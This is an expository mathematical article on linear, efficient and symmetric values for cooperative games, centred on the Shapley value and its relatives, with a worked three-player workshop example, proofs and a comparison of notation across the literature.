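# Linear, efficient and symmetric (LES) values for cooperative games

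## Cooperative games and the three requirements

A cooperative game is a mathematical model of a group of people, firms or countries that can earn something together and must then divide it. The model records what each possible subgroup could earn, but leaves out other details of the members' dealings, such as who makes the first offer, who knows what and who walks out. A value is a rule that assigns each member a payoff based on what the subgroups could earn. Linear, efficient and symmetric (LES) values, which some authors call ELS or ESL values, are one family of such rules. The best known is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. The family also includes equal division, the solidarity value and equal surplus division.

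### Games, worths and values

A TU game has two parts: a finite group N of n players, and a function v that assigns a number v(S), the worth of S, to every coalition S that some or all of them could form. The empty coalition has worth 0. "TU" stands for transferable utility, which means that players can transfer worth to one another at a one-to-one rate, like money (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). A three-player game is a list of seven numbers, one for each non-empty coalition.

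In a three-player example, player 1 owns a workshop and earns 12 alone. Player 2 is a salesman who earns 0 alone, but he and player 1 earn 30 together. Player 3 adds nothing to any coalition. If we write v(12) for the worth of the coalition {1, 2}, and likewise for the others, the game is v(1) = 12, v(2) = v(3) = 0, v(12) = 30, v(13) = 12, v(23) = 0 and v(N) = 30.

The marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S without i is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the change in worth when i joins. The salesman's marginal contribution is 18 to any coalition that includes the owner and 0 to any other. Player 3's marginal contribution is 0 to every coalition, so player 3 is a null player. Many authors call this a "dummy player". Others, such as Endriss (2025) in the lecture slides *Fairness in Coalitional Games*, use "dummy" only for a player who adds exactly its stand-alone worth to every coalition.

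A value φ assigns payoffs φ₁(v), …, φₙ(v) to the players of every game v. Shapley proposed one in *A value for n-person games* (1953) because game theory assumes that players can evaluate every prospect, including that of having to play a game. Without a way to evaluate games, the theory can handle only situations in which games do not depend on other games. This motivation had little to do with fairness. Shapley explicitly assumed that utility is objective and transferable, that games are cooperative, and that v represents the game adequately. The last assumption is strong, because no value can take account of effort, need or past promises if v leaves them out.

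### Efficiency and symmetry

A value is efficient if the payoffs in every game add up to the worth of the whole group:

φ₁(v) + … + φₙ(v) = v(N).

Efficiency ensures that the payoffs add up to the amount available. With 30 to divide, payoffs that total 25 leave 5 unallocated, and payoffs that total 35 need 5 from outside. Serrano points out that the name is slightly misleading. If two players earn 10 each alone but only 15 together, an efficient value divides the 15, although the players would earn 20 in total by staying apart. The name fits superadditive games, such as the workshop game, in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. For some uses, the total hardly matters. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* that efficiency amounts to a normalisation when the goal is only to rank the players, and they cite experiments in which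 rules without it often did better.

Symmetry means that players who make the same contributions receive the same payoff. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every coalition S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v). Shapley's own version requires that when the players are relabeled, the payoffs move with the labels and don't otherwise change. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value* uses this version. The two versions are equivalent for values that are also linear and efficient.

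The argument for symmetry is that v contains all the model's information about the players, so if two players are interchangeable in v, only their names could justify giving them different payoffs. But v may omit something that ought to count. For example, two towns may save equal amounts by joining a water scheme even though one has a hundred times as many inhabitants as the other. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes a case from statistics, where the players are the inputs of a predictive model. If one input is known to cause another, some researchers would give up symmetry so that the cause gets the credit.

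### Linearity

A value is linear if

φ(αv + βw) = αφ(v) + βφ(w)

for all games v and w on the same players and all numbers α and β. The combined game αv + βw gives each coalition S the worth αv(S) + βw(S). Few people object to the scaling: if everyone counts in cents and no longer in euros, every payoff should grow by a factor of 100. They object to the addition. Why should the division of a combined game be the sum of two separate divisions?

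Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, treats a value as a player's evaluation of a game before it begins, which gives a decent argument for linearity. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the players play v or w. Before the toss, player i expects half of φᵢ(v) plus half of φᵢ(w). Each coalition S likewise expects a worth of half v(S) plus half w(S), so the players already face a game, the average of v and w. The value of this average game to player i should therefore equal half of φᵢ(v) plus half of φᵢ(w).

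The argument is weaker if a value is meant to be a fair division of money already earned. The workshop's takings can be treated as the sum of two games, one in which the owner earns 12 alone and one in which she and the salesman earn 18 together. A linear value divides the 18 without regard to the 12. Owner and salesman are symmetric in the second game, so they must get equal amounts from it. Anyone who thinks the salesman deserves more than half of the 18 because the owner already has her 12 is rejecting linearity.

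Game theorists tend to concede that additivity is harder to justify than Shapley's other axioms. Serrano regards it as a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple but has less normative content than the others, and Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, also see less normative content in it. Endriss tells students that the case for the other axioms is convincing but that "some may disagree" with additivity. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the sum of two games means much.

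Li and colleagues found two four-player games whose Shapley payoffs each give the best possible ranking of the players, but whose summed payoffs give the worst possible ranking for the combined game. They score a ranking by letting the players join one at a time, from the highest payoff to the lowest, and adding up the worths of the growing coalitions; a higher total is better. The Shapley payoffs rank the players 4, 3, 2, 1 in one game and 1, 2, 3, 4 in the other. Adding the payoffs gives the ranking 1, 4, 3, 2, which has a total of −30 in the combined game, while the best of the 24 possible orders has a total of 0. A random search found the example immediately, so such pairs cannot be very rare. This is a reason for caution when using values to pick out the most useful players. It matters less for dividing money, since a division can be fair and still score poorly.

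### Unanimity games and dividends

Linearity lets us break a game into pieces, divide the worth of each piece among the players, and add up the results. The pieces are usually unanimity games. For a non-empty coalition A, the unanimity game u_A assigns worth 1 to every coalition that contains all of A, and 0 to every other coalition.

To write a game v as a sum of such pieces, work upwards from the smallest coalitions. Give each single player i the number d({i}) = v({i}), then give every larger coalition A

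d(A) = v(A) − the sum of d(B) over all non-empty coalitions B inside A and smaller than A.

The number d(A) is the dividend of A, or Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. It is what A earns beyond everything that its smaller subcoalitions have already brought in. By construction the dividends of all coalitions inside S add up to v(S). Since u_A(S) equals 1 exactly when A lies inside S, this is the same as

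v = the sum of d(A)·u_A over all non-empty A.

The procedure leaves no choice at any step, so each game has only one such list of dividends. In linear algebra terms, the 2ⁿ − 1 unanimity games form a basis of the space of games (Feys, 2026, *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions*). *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025) gives a direct formula for the dividend of A, which is the sum of the worths of all subcoalitions B of A, with a plus sign if A and B differ by an even number of players and a minus sign if they differ by an odd number.

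In the workshop game, d({1}) = 12 and d({1, 2}) = 30 − 12 − 0 = 18. Every other dividend is 0. For example, the dividend of the whole group is 30 − 12 − 18 = 0. So v = 12·u₁ + 18·u₁₂, the same two games into which we split the takings above. Player 3 contributes to neither game. In general, a player is null exactly when every coalition that contains the player has dividend 0.

Dividends can be negative. Suppose three players vote by majority and any two of them can win a prize of 1. The three pairs each have a dividend of 1, for a total of 3. The whole group is worth only 1, so its dividend is −2.

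### The Shapley value

Let the players enter a room one by one, and pay each of them its marginal contribution to those already inside. The payments depend on the order of arrival, so average them over all n! orders. The result is the Shapley value. For the workshop game there are six orders:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
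| 2, 1, 3 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 21 | 9 | 0 |

Many orders put the same set S, with s members, in front of player i. The s players can arrive in s! ways and those after i in (n − s − 1)! ways, which gives the formula

Shᵢ(v) = the sum over all S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Dividends make the computation shorter. In a unanimity game u_A, only the last member of A to arrive contributes anything, and each member is last equally often, so each gets 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of players in A. Adding up the pieces of v,

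Shᵢ(v) = the sum of d(A)/|A| over all A that contain i.

Each coalition's members share its dividend equally. The owner therefore gets 12 + 18/2 = 21, the salesman gets 18/2 = 9, and player 3 gets nothing, as in the table.

Shapley proved in 1953 that this rule, now called the Shapley value, is the only value that is linear, efficient and symmetric and gives every null player 0. Half of the proof checks that the Shapley value has these properties. It is efficient because the contributions in any single order add up to v(N), since each player's contribution starts from the worth at which the previous one stopped, and averaging preserves this total. It is symmetric because swapping two symmetric players i and j in an order swaps their contributions, so their averages over all orders are equal. It is linear because contributions are differences of worths, so they add and scale as games do. A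 null player contributes 0 in every order, so its average is also 0.

For the other half, take any value φ with the four properties and apply it to a game c·u_A, where c is a number. Players outside A are null and get 0. Any two members of A are symmetric, since a coalition that lacks both is still worth 0 after one of them joins, so all members get the same amount. By efficiency these amounts add up to c, so each member gets c/|A|. Every game v is a sum of games d(A)·u_A, so by linearity φᵢ(v) is the sum of d(A)/|A| over the coalitions A that contain i, which is the Shapley value.

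The last step used only addition, which is all Shapley required. Without the null player requirement, addition no longer guarantees that payoffs scale with worth, although the only exceptions are discontinuous rules. The definition of an LES value therefore includes scaling.

The theorem depends less on additivity, the disputed axiom, than its proof suggests. Neyman (1989) showed in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* that the axioms need only apply to the games obtained by adding and subtracting subgames of v, which removes the need to add unrelated games. H. Peyton Young (1985) dropped additivity altogether. He required that a player's payoff depend only on its own marginal contributions, and proved that with efficiency and symmetry this again leaves only the Shapley value. Basteck and Huettner keep the null player requirement and replace additivity with protection against manipulation, requiring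 that no coalition can raise its members' total payoff by shifting worth among its own subcoalitions or by lowering its own worth.

Hart describes another way to reach the Shapley value, which he found with Andreu Mas-Colell. It assigns every game a single number, its potential, so that the players' marginal contributions to the potential add up to v(N). If the empty game has potential 0, there is only one way to assign the potentials, and the players' marginal contributions are their Shapley payoffs. The workshop game has potential 21. Without the owner the potential falls to 0, without the salesman it falls to 12, and without player 3 it stays at 21, so the marginal contributions are again 21, 9 and 0.

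So a reader who distrusts additivity can still accept the Shapley value. Young's theorem does not support the other LES values in this way, because any other efficient and symmetric value must violate his condition. Such a value gives some player different payoffs in two games even though the player's marginal contributions are the same in both.

Feys gives the standard complaint about the null player requirement, that a member of society who cannot contribute may still be entitled to a share of what the others produce. *Null player neutrality in TU-games* (2026) is one of several works that replace the requirement with a weaker condition. Without any such condition, (21, 9, 0) is no longer the only possible division in the workshop game. Equal division, which pays (10, 10, 10), is one of the other rules that are linear, efficient and symmetric.

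## One weight for each coalition size

Some people are paid whatever they contribute. Hernández-Lamoneda, Juárez and Sánchez-Sánchez (2008), in *Solutions without dummy axiom for TU cooperative games*, mention the waiter who earns a minimum salary even when the restaurant is empty. A value that allows such payments violates the null player requirement, but it can still be linear, efficient and symmetric. For n players, the values that meet these three conditions are described by n − 1 numbers that can be chosen freely, one for each coalition size below n.

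### The theorem

A value φ is linear, efficient and symmetric if and only if there are numbers b(0), b(1), …, b(n), with b(0) = 0 and b(n) = 1, such that for every game v and every player i

φᵢ(v) = the sum over all S without i of [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [b(s + 1)·v(S ∪ {i}) − b(s)·v(S)],

where s is the number of players in S. The other n − 1 numbers are free. They may be negative or larger than 1, and two different sequences always give two different values.

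The factor with the factorials is the same as in the Shapley value's formula. The only addition is the weight b, which multiplies each coalition's worth and depends on the coalition's size. If b(1) to b(n) are all 1, the formula gives the Shapley value. The condition b(0) = 0 is a convention, because the empty coalition has worth 0 anyway.

In the workshop game, where the owner earns 12 alone and 30 with the salesman, player 3 can join four coalitions. The empty coalition contributes 0 to player 3's payoff, and so does the salesman alone. The owner alone contributes (1/6)·[12b(2) − 12b(1)], and the owner and salesman together contribute (1/3)·[30 − 30b(2)]. The same calculation for the other two players gives these payoffs:

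- Player 1 (owner): 10 + 4b(1) + 7b(2)
- Player 2 (salesman): 10 − 2b(1) + b(2)
- Player 3: 10 − 2b(1) − 8b(2)

| Value | Weights for n players | b(1), b(2) here | Owner | Salesman | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | all 1 | 1, 1 | 21 | 9 | 0 |
| Solidarity value | b(s) = 1/(s + 1) for s < n | 1/2, 1/3 | 43/3 | 28/3 | 19/3 |
| Equal surplus division (ES) | b(1) = n − 1, then 0 up to b(n − 1) | 2, 0 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
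| Equal division (ED) | 0 up to b(n − 1) | 0, 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| ENSC value | 0 up to b(n − 2), b(n − 1) = n − 1 | 0, 2 | 24 | 12 | −6 |

The solidarity value, which Nowak and Radzik introduced in 1994, splits each newcomer's marginal contribution equally among all members of the coalition, including the newcomer. ES gives each player its stand-alone worth and divides the rest equally, so the owner gets 12 plus a third of the remaining 18. The ENSC value starts from what the whole group would lose if a player left: 30 for the owner, 18 for the salesman and nothing for player 3. These losses add up to 48, which is 18 more than the group's worth of 30, so the rule takes 6 from each player and leaves player 3 with −6.

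In this game the three axioms don't exclude any division of the 30. For example, the weights b(1) = 10/3 and b(2) = −10/3 give all of it to player 3. The axioms constrain a rule only across games, because the same weights must apply to every three-player game. Suppose that players 1 and 2 earn 1 together, no other proper coalition earns anything, and the whole group earns 1. These weights would then give player 3 a payoff of 13/9 and players 1 and 2 a payoff of −2/9 each. Few people would want such a rule, but a further axiom is needed to exclude it.

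### Two amounts in each unanimity game

The proof starts from the unanimity games u_A. Let A have a players, where a < n. The members of A are interchangeable in u_A, and so are the outsiders. A symmetric value therefore gives every member the same amount m(a) and every outsider the same amount r(a). Both amounts depend only on the size of A, because relabeling the players can turn any coalition of size a into any other.

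Efficiency links the two amounts. The a members and the n − a outsiders must receive 1 in total, so

a·m(a) + (n − a)·r(a) = 1.

Once we choose r(a), this equation determines m(a). If A is the whole group, there are no outsiders and each player gets 1/n. The game v is the sum of the games d(A)·u_A, where d(A) is the dividend of A. By linearity, player i's payoff in v is the sum of d(A)·m(a) over the coalitions A that contain i, plus the sum of d(A)·r(a) over those that don't.

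So the n − 1 numbers r(1), …, r(n − 1) determine an LES value. The recipe produces a linear, efficient and symmetric rule for any choice of these numbers. Feys uses this argument to show that the family has n − 1 dimensions.

With three players, there are seven unanimity games with three payoffs each, so a value that is only required to be linear has 21 free numbers. Symmetry reduces them to five: one amount for members and one for outsiders at each of the coalition sizes 1 and 2, and one amount for members at size 3. Efficiency then reduces them to two. For n players, the counts are n(2ⁿ − 1), 2n − 1 and n − 1. With ten players, they are 10,230, 19 and 9, so symmetry removes far more free numbers than efficiency does.

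### The Shapley value of a rescaled game

The numbers r(a) could also serve as the family's parameters, but the weights b are easier to apply to a list of worths. Multiplying the worth of each coalition S by b(s) gives a new game with worths b(s)·v(S). The theorem's formula is the Shapley formula for this new game, so an LES value of v is the Shapley value of a rescaled v.

This proves one direction of the theorem. Rescaling preserves sums and multiples of games, so the resulting value is linear. All coalitions of the same size have the same weight, so the value is symmetric. Since b(n) = 1, the worth of the whole group is unchanged, so the payoffs still add up to v(N).

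For the other direction, we need to find weights that match any given amounts r(1), …, r(n − 1). Rescale the unanimity game u_A and look at an outsider. When an outsider joins a coalition of size s that contains all of A, the rescaled worth changes from b(s) to b(s + 1). When it joins any other coalition, nothing changes. The outsider's Shapley payoff is therefore

r(a) = the sum over s = a, …, n − 1 of K(s) · [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] · [b(s + 1) − b(s)],

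where K(s) is the number of coalitions of size s that contain A but not this outsider. The weight b(a) occurs only in the first term, and its factor there is not zero. We can therefore find the weights one at a time from the top. The number r(n − 1) equals [1 − b(n − 1)]/n, which determines b(n − 1). Then r(n − 2) determines b(n − 2), and so on down to b(1). Each step has exactly one solution, so each LES value has exactly one sequence of weights. This completes the proof.

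For three players, the two steps are

b(2) = 1 − 3r(2) and b(1) = 2 − b(2) − 6r(1).

Under ES, for example, if player 1 alone is responsible for a worth of 1, that player gets all of it as stand-alone worth, so r(1) = 0. If it takes two players to earn the 1, nobody has any stand-alone worth, so each of the three players gets 1/3 and r(2) = 1/3. The equations then give b(2) = 0 and b(1) = 2, as in the table.

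An LES value can pay a null player because that player may no longer be null in the rescaled game. With the solidarity weights, the worth of the owner alone falls from 12 to 6, that of the owner and salesman from 30 to 10, and that of the owner and player 3 from 12 to 4. The whole group still earns 30. Player 3 now reduces worth by 2 when joining the owner, and raises it by 20 when joining the owner and salesman. The Shapley formula gives these changes weights of 1/6 and 1/3, so player 3 receives 19/3.

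The weights also show why no other LES value meets Young's condition on marginal contributions. In the theorem's formula, the difference b(s + 1)·v(S ∪ {i}) − b(s)·v(S) is a multiple of player i's marginal contribution to S only if b(s + 1) = b(s). If that holds for every s from 1 to n − 1, all the weights equal b(n), which is 1. *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (Crisman and Orrison, 2015) reaches the same conclusion by algebra.

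### Equal treatment and independence from names

The proof used the relabeling version of symmetry, also called independence from names. The version for interchangeable players, called equal treatment, looks weaker because it concerns one game at a time. It doesn't obviously prevent a rule from giving the members of {1, 2} more in their unanimity game than it gives the members of {1, 3} in theirs.

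For linear and efficient values, however, equal treatment is enough. Suppose a value has these three properties. In u_A, every member of A gets the same amount m_A and every outsider gets the same amount r_A, but for now these amounts may depend on which players are in A. Take a coalition B and two players i and j outside it. Let A be B with i added and A′ be B with j added.

In the game u_A + u_A′, players i and j are interchangeable. If a coalition lacks both of them, then adding either one raises its worth by 1 if it contains all of B, and by 0 otherwise. Player i is a member of A and an outsider to A′, while j is the reverse, so equal treatment and linearity give

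m_A + r_A′ = r_A + m_A′.

So the gap between a member's and an outsider's payoff is the same for A and A′. By efficiency, the payoffs in each of the two games add up to 1. Since the gap and the total are the same in both games, so are the member's and the outsider's payoffs. We can turn any coalition into any other of the same size by exchanging one player at a time, so these payoffs depend only on the coalition's size. The value therefore does not depend on players' names in any unanimity game and, by linearity, in any game.

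Without efficiency, a linear rule can satisfy equal treatment and still depend on the players' names. Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues (2008) give the example of an asymmetric rule that assigns every player v(1) + 2v(2) + 3v(3). This rule is linear but not efficient, and it satisfies equal treatment because all players always get the same amount. In the workshop game each player gets 12, but if the owner and player 3 swap numbers, each gets 36.

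Malawski showed in *A Note on Equal Treatment and Symmetry of Values* (2020) that additivity can replace linearity, and that the null player requirement can replace efficiency. If a player's payoff depends only on its own marginal contributions, the two versions of symmetry are equivalent without any other assumption.

A still weaker condition leads to a much larger family. Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues define coalitional independence, which requires that when only one coalition's worth changes, its members' payoffs all change by the same amount, and the outsiders' payoffs all change by the same amount as each other's. Together with additivity and efficiency, this allows a separate weight for every coalition except the whole group, or 2ⁿ − 2 weights for n players. With ten players, that is 1,022 weights, compared with nine for an LES value. Adding the null player requirement leaves only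 the Shapley value. The Shapley value can therefore be characterized without assuming full symmetry, although the theorem's single weight per coalition size depends on that assumption.

### Coalitions with and without a player

The sum in the theorem has a simpler form if we sort the coalitions by size. Player i belongs to (n − 1)!/[(s − 1)!(n − s)!] coalitions of size s. The worth of each of them enters player i's payoff with the factor b(s)·(s − 1)!(n − s)!/n!, which is b(s)/n divided by the number of these coalitions. Their worths therefore add b(s)/n times their mean. The coalitions of size s without i subtract b(s)/n times their own mean. The whole group has only one coalition of its size, with weight 1, and it adds v(N)/n. So

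φᵢ(v) = v(N)/n + (1/n) · the sum over s = 1, …, n − 1 of b(s) · [mean worth of size-s coalitions with i − mean worth of size-s coalitions without i].

Every LES value thus starts from equal division and corrects it, size by size, according to how well coalitions with the player do compared with those without. The weight b(s) sets the strength of the correction. The workshop game has these means:

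| Player | Size 1: with | Size 1: without | Difference | Size 2: with | Size 2: without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 12 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Salesman | 0 | 6 | −6 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 0 | 6 | −6 | 6 | 30 | −24 |

Dividing the differences by 3 gives the coefficients of b(1) and b(2) found earlier. In every game, the differences at each size add up to zero, so the corrections only move worth between players. This is why efficiency doesn't restrict the weights b(1) to b(n−1).

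In 2008, Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues described the same thing as a series of transfers. Everyone first gets v(N)/n. Then, for each smaller coalition S, the players outside it pay its members an amount proportional to v(S). With the Shapley weights, each player in the workshop game starts with 10. The owner earns 12 alone, so the other two pay her 2 each. She and the salesman earn 30 together, so player 3 pays each of them 5. She and player 3 earn 12 together, so the salesman pays each of them 2. The owner ends with 10 + 4 + 5 + 2 = 21, the salesman with 10 − 2 + 5 − 4 = 9, and player 3 with 10 − 2 − 10 + 2 = 0. Other LES values multiply the transfers for coalitions of size s by b(s).

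If a coalition's worth depends only on its size, all the differences are zero and every LES value divides v(N) equally. Hernández-Lamoneda, Juárez and Sánchez-Sánchez (2007), in *Dissection of solutions in cooperative game theory using representation techniques*, also proved that, conversely, a linear and symmetric value must be efficient if it divides v(N) equally in all such games.

LES values ignore much of the information in a game. A ten-player game has 1,023 worths, but its LES payoffs depend only on 82 numbers, which are v(N) and nine independent differences at each of nine coalition sizes. Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues describe exactly which games have no effect on the payoffs of any linear symmetric value. In one of their four-player examples, the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4} are worth 1, the pairs {1, 4} and {2, 3} are worth −1, and every other coalition is worth 0. Each player belongs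 to one pair worth 1 and one pair worth −1, so each gets 0. Adding this game to any other four-player game leaves all LES payoffs unchanged, even if it gives players 1 and 2 a reason to break away. This is a serious limitation for anyone who cares which particular partners work well together, and no choice of weights can remove it.

### The difference between two payoffs

Often the question is who should get more, and by how much. If we subtract player j's payoff from player i's, all coalitions that contain both or neither cancel out. What remains is

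φᵢ(v) − φⱼ(v) = the sum over all S without i and j of [s!(n − s − 2)!/(n − 1)!] · b(s + 1) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j})].

In *Socially acceptable values for cooperative tu games*, Driessen and Radzik derive this formula from the theorem. The formula compares players i and j as alternative partners for the same coalition S. The factorials again produce an average for each size. The difference in payoffs is the mean, over the sizes from 1 to n − 1, of b at that size times the average gain from having i in place of j.

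The salesman and player 3 both earn nothing alone, so b(1) has no effect on the difference between their payoffs. The owner and the salesman together earn 30, while the owner and player 3 together earn 12. Half of this difference of 18, multiplied by b(2), gives a payoff difference of 9b(2). The salesman therefore gets 9 more than player 3 under the Shapley value, 3 more under the solidarity value and 18 more under the ENSC value. They get the same amount under ES and ED, even though player 3, unlike the salesman, is unproductive.

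The owner gets 6b(1) + 6b(2) more than the salesman. For the Shapley value, ES and the ENSC value, b(1) and b(2) add up to 2 here, so all three give the owner 12 more. They differ in what they give player 3.

### Discovery and notation

Game theorists have found this theorem several times. Norman Kleinberg and Jeffrey Weiss began the algebraic approach in 1985, studying games through the permutations of their players. This approach splits the space of games into the smallest pieces that every relabeling of the players maps to themselves. By Schur's lemma, a linear symmetric value acts on each relevant piece as a multiple of one fixed map. This leaves 2n − 1 multipliers to choose.

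Crisman and Orrison credit a 1986 paper by Kleinberg and Weiss with the condition for efficiency, which fixes n of the multipliers and leaves n − 1 free. This result is already essentially the theorem. Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues took up the approach in 2007 and found almost no other use of it in the literature. *Induced Representations in Cooperative Games with Homogeneous Groups of Players* (2026) still builds on the same decomposition.

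Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo (1998) gave an explicit formula as a lemma in *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games*. Driessen and Radzik credit them with it and trace the version with b to their own papers of 2002 and 2003. Two more articles gave formulas for the whole family in 2008. Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues wrote one and acknowledge the similar expression of 1998. The other, Chameni Nembua and Andjiga's *Linear, efficient and symmetric values for TU-games*, also relates the family to the Shapley value and equal division. Chameni Nembua (2012), in *Linear efficient and symmetric values for TU-games*, calls the two 2008 discoveries independent and doesn't mention the 1998 lemma in the abstract.

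The 2008 proof by Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues is shorter than the one that uses unanimity games. It uses games in which one coalition S is worth 1 and all others 0. If S is not the whole group, the payoffs must add up to 0, so the members' total and the outsiders' total cancel. This gives one free number for each coalition size below n, and adding up the one-coalition games gives the transfers described above. The article assumes additivity and continuity, which together imply linearity.

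Because of this history, the same value has different sequences in different papers. The next table compares the sequences for ES with three players.

| Where | Relation to b(s) | ES, three players |
|---|---|---|
| Driessen and Radzik | b(s) itself | 2, 0 |
| Ruiz and colleagues | b(s) divided by the number of coalitions of size s | 2/3, 0 |
| Hernández-Lamoneda and colleagues (2008) | b(s) times (s − 1)!(n − s − 1)!/n! | 1/3, 0 |
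| Crisman and Orrison | b(s) divided by n − 1 | 1, 0 |
| Chameni Nembua | b(s) in position s + 1, after a first entry of 1 | 1, 2, 0 |

The last line is the easiest to misread. *Linear efficient and symmetric values for TU-games* (Chameni Nembua, 2010), the working-paper version, lists the share of each marginal contribution that the newcomer keeps. The first entry of this sequence is fixed at 1, whereas b has its last entry fixed at 1. For the Shapley value both sequences consist entirely of ones, so checking that case won't reveal the shift. Reading the first two entries for ES, 1 and 2, as b(1) and b(2) gives workshop payoffs of (28, 10, −8) instead of (18, 6, 6). Both sets of payoffs add up to 30, so checking the total won't reveal the mistake either.

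*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026), a paper on explaining the predictions of machine learning models, uses the convention of the theorem above, with b(0) = 0 and b(n) = 1. Feys instead measures how close a value is to equal division at each size of dividend. A safe way to identify any of these sequences is to compute the payoffs for ES, since its weights differ from size to size and its payoffs are easy to work out directly.

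## What the weights say about newcomers and null players

For ES with three players, Chameni Nembua's sequence is 1, 2, 0, while the weights b(1) and b(2) are 2 and 0. The extra 1 at the front comes from a different account of the same payoffs. As in Shapley's account, the players enter a room one by one in random order, but a newcomer does not have to keep everything it contributes. Chameni Nembua argues that the whole coalition creates the marginal contribution, so giving all of it to the last player to arrive may be excessive.

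### What a newcomer keeps

Suppose n players join a coalition one at a time. The player who brings the coalition to size s keeps a share α(s) of its marginal contribution, and the other s − 1 members split the rest equally. The first player has nobody to share with, so α(1) = 1. The other n − 1 shares can be chosen freely. A player's payoff is the average of what it receives over all orders of arrival.

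Under the solidarity value, α(s) = 1/s. In the workshop game, if player 3 arrives first, then the owner, then the salesman, the owner adds 12, of which she and player 3 take 6 each. The salesman then adds 18, of which all three take 6 each. The table gives the payoffs to the owner, the salesman and player 3 in every order, for the solidarity value and for ES.

| Order of arrival | Solidarity value (shares 1, 1/2, 1/3) | ES (shares 1, 2, 0) |
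|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 21, 9, 0 | −6, 36, 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 18, 6, 6 | 21, 0, 9 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 15, 15, 0 | 60, −30, 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 15, 15 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12, 6, 12 | 33, 0, −3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 10, 10, 10 | 0, 15, 15 |
| Average | 43/3, 28/3, 19/3 | 18, 6, 6 |

Malawski (2013), in *"Procedural" values for cooperative games*, studied the same kind of sharing, in which newcomers may share only with earlier arrivals. Stach and Bertini (2025), in *Sub-coalitional Egalitarian and Solidarity values*, proved by counting orders that equal sharing always gives the solidarity value. A similar count gives the weights for any list of shares.

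Suppose one coalition T of size s, smaller than the whole group, is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0. The first s players to arrive form T with probability 1/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. In all other orders nobody gets anything. If T forms, its members receive a total of 1. Each is equally likely to have arrived last, so each gets 1/s on average, whatever α(s) is.

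The next player to arrive brings the worth back down to 0. This newcomer bears the share α(s + 1) of the loss, and the members of T bear the rest. Together they keep 1 − [1 − α(s + 1)] = α(s + 1), so each member's average payoff in this game is α(s + 1)/[s·C(n, s)]. The theorem of the previous section gives the same member b(s)/[s·C(n, s)]. Hence

b(s) = α(s + 1) for s = 1, …, n − 1.

These games form a basis together with the game in which only the whole group earns 1, which both accounts divide equally. The two accounts therefore agree in every game. The weight b(s) is the part of its worth that a coalition of size s keeps, on average, when one more player joins.

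| Value | α(2) | α(s) for sizes between 2 and n | α(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solidarity value | 1/2 | 1/s | 1/n |
| ED | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ES | n − 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ENSC value | 0 | 0 | n − 1 |
| Consensus value (average of Shapley and ES) | n/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A share above 1 means that the newcomer takes more than it adds, and the players already present lose the difference. When the owner joins the salesman under ES, she adds 30 and takes 60, so he loses 30. The average over all orders is a reasonable division, although no workshop would divide its worth this way at each arrival. The share is large because a player's stand-alone worth affects the contributions only in orders where that player comes first, which is one order in n. In those orders the player must receive n − 1 times its stand-alone worth to end up with the right average. It receives that worth once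 on arrival, and the other n − 2 times must come from the second player.

When the share is below 0, a newcomer who adds value has to pay the others. For example, under the weights 10/3 and −10/3, which gave all 30 to player 3, a salesman who arrives last adds 18 and has to pay 60, and the other two get 39 each. Restricting shares to between 0 and 1 rules out such cases, and two fairness conditions require exactly this range.

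### A null player for every rule

A player i in a coalition S can be the last of its members to arrive, or one of the others can. Adding up what i receives in these s cases gives i's total gain from belonging to S. If S has at least two members, the gain is

gᵢ(S) = α(s)·[v(S) − v(S without i)] + [(1 − α(s))/(s − 1)] · the sum over the other members j of [v(S) − v(S without j)].

When player i is alone, its gain is v({i}). Chameni Nembua calls a player null for the shares α if its gain is 0 in every coalition it belongs to. His generalised null player axiom requires that such a player receive 0. For each list of shares, the LES value with those shares is the only LES value that satisfies the axiom.

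The proof follows Shapley's, with different games in place of the unanimity games. Each coalition A of size a has a game in which A is worth 1 and coalitions that don't contain A are worth 0. For larger coalitions that contain A, the worth is multiplied by 1 − [1 − α(s)]·a/(s − 1) at each step from size s − 1 to size s. This factor makes the gains of all players outside A zero, so they receive nothing under the axiom. The games form a basis, since each is worth 1 at its own coalition and 0 at every coalition that doesn't contain it. The rest of Shapley's argument applies unchanged.

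With the Shapley shares, the factor is always 1 and the games are the unanimity games. A null player is then null in the usual sense, meaning that it never contributes anything. For the solidarity value, a player is null if the members' average marginal contribution is 0 in every coalition that includes the player. For ED, a player is null if every coalition that includes it is worth 0. Game theorists call this a nullifying player because anyone who cooperates with it earns nothing.

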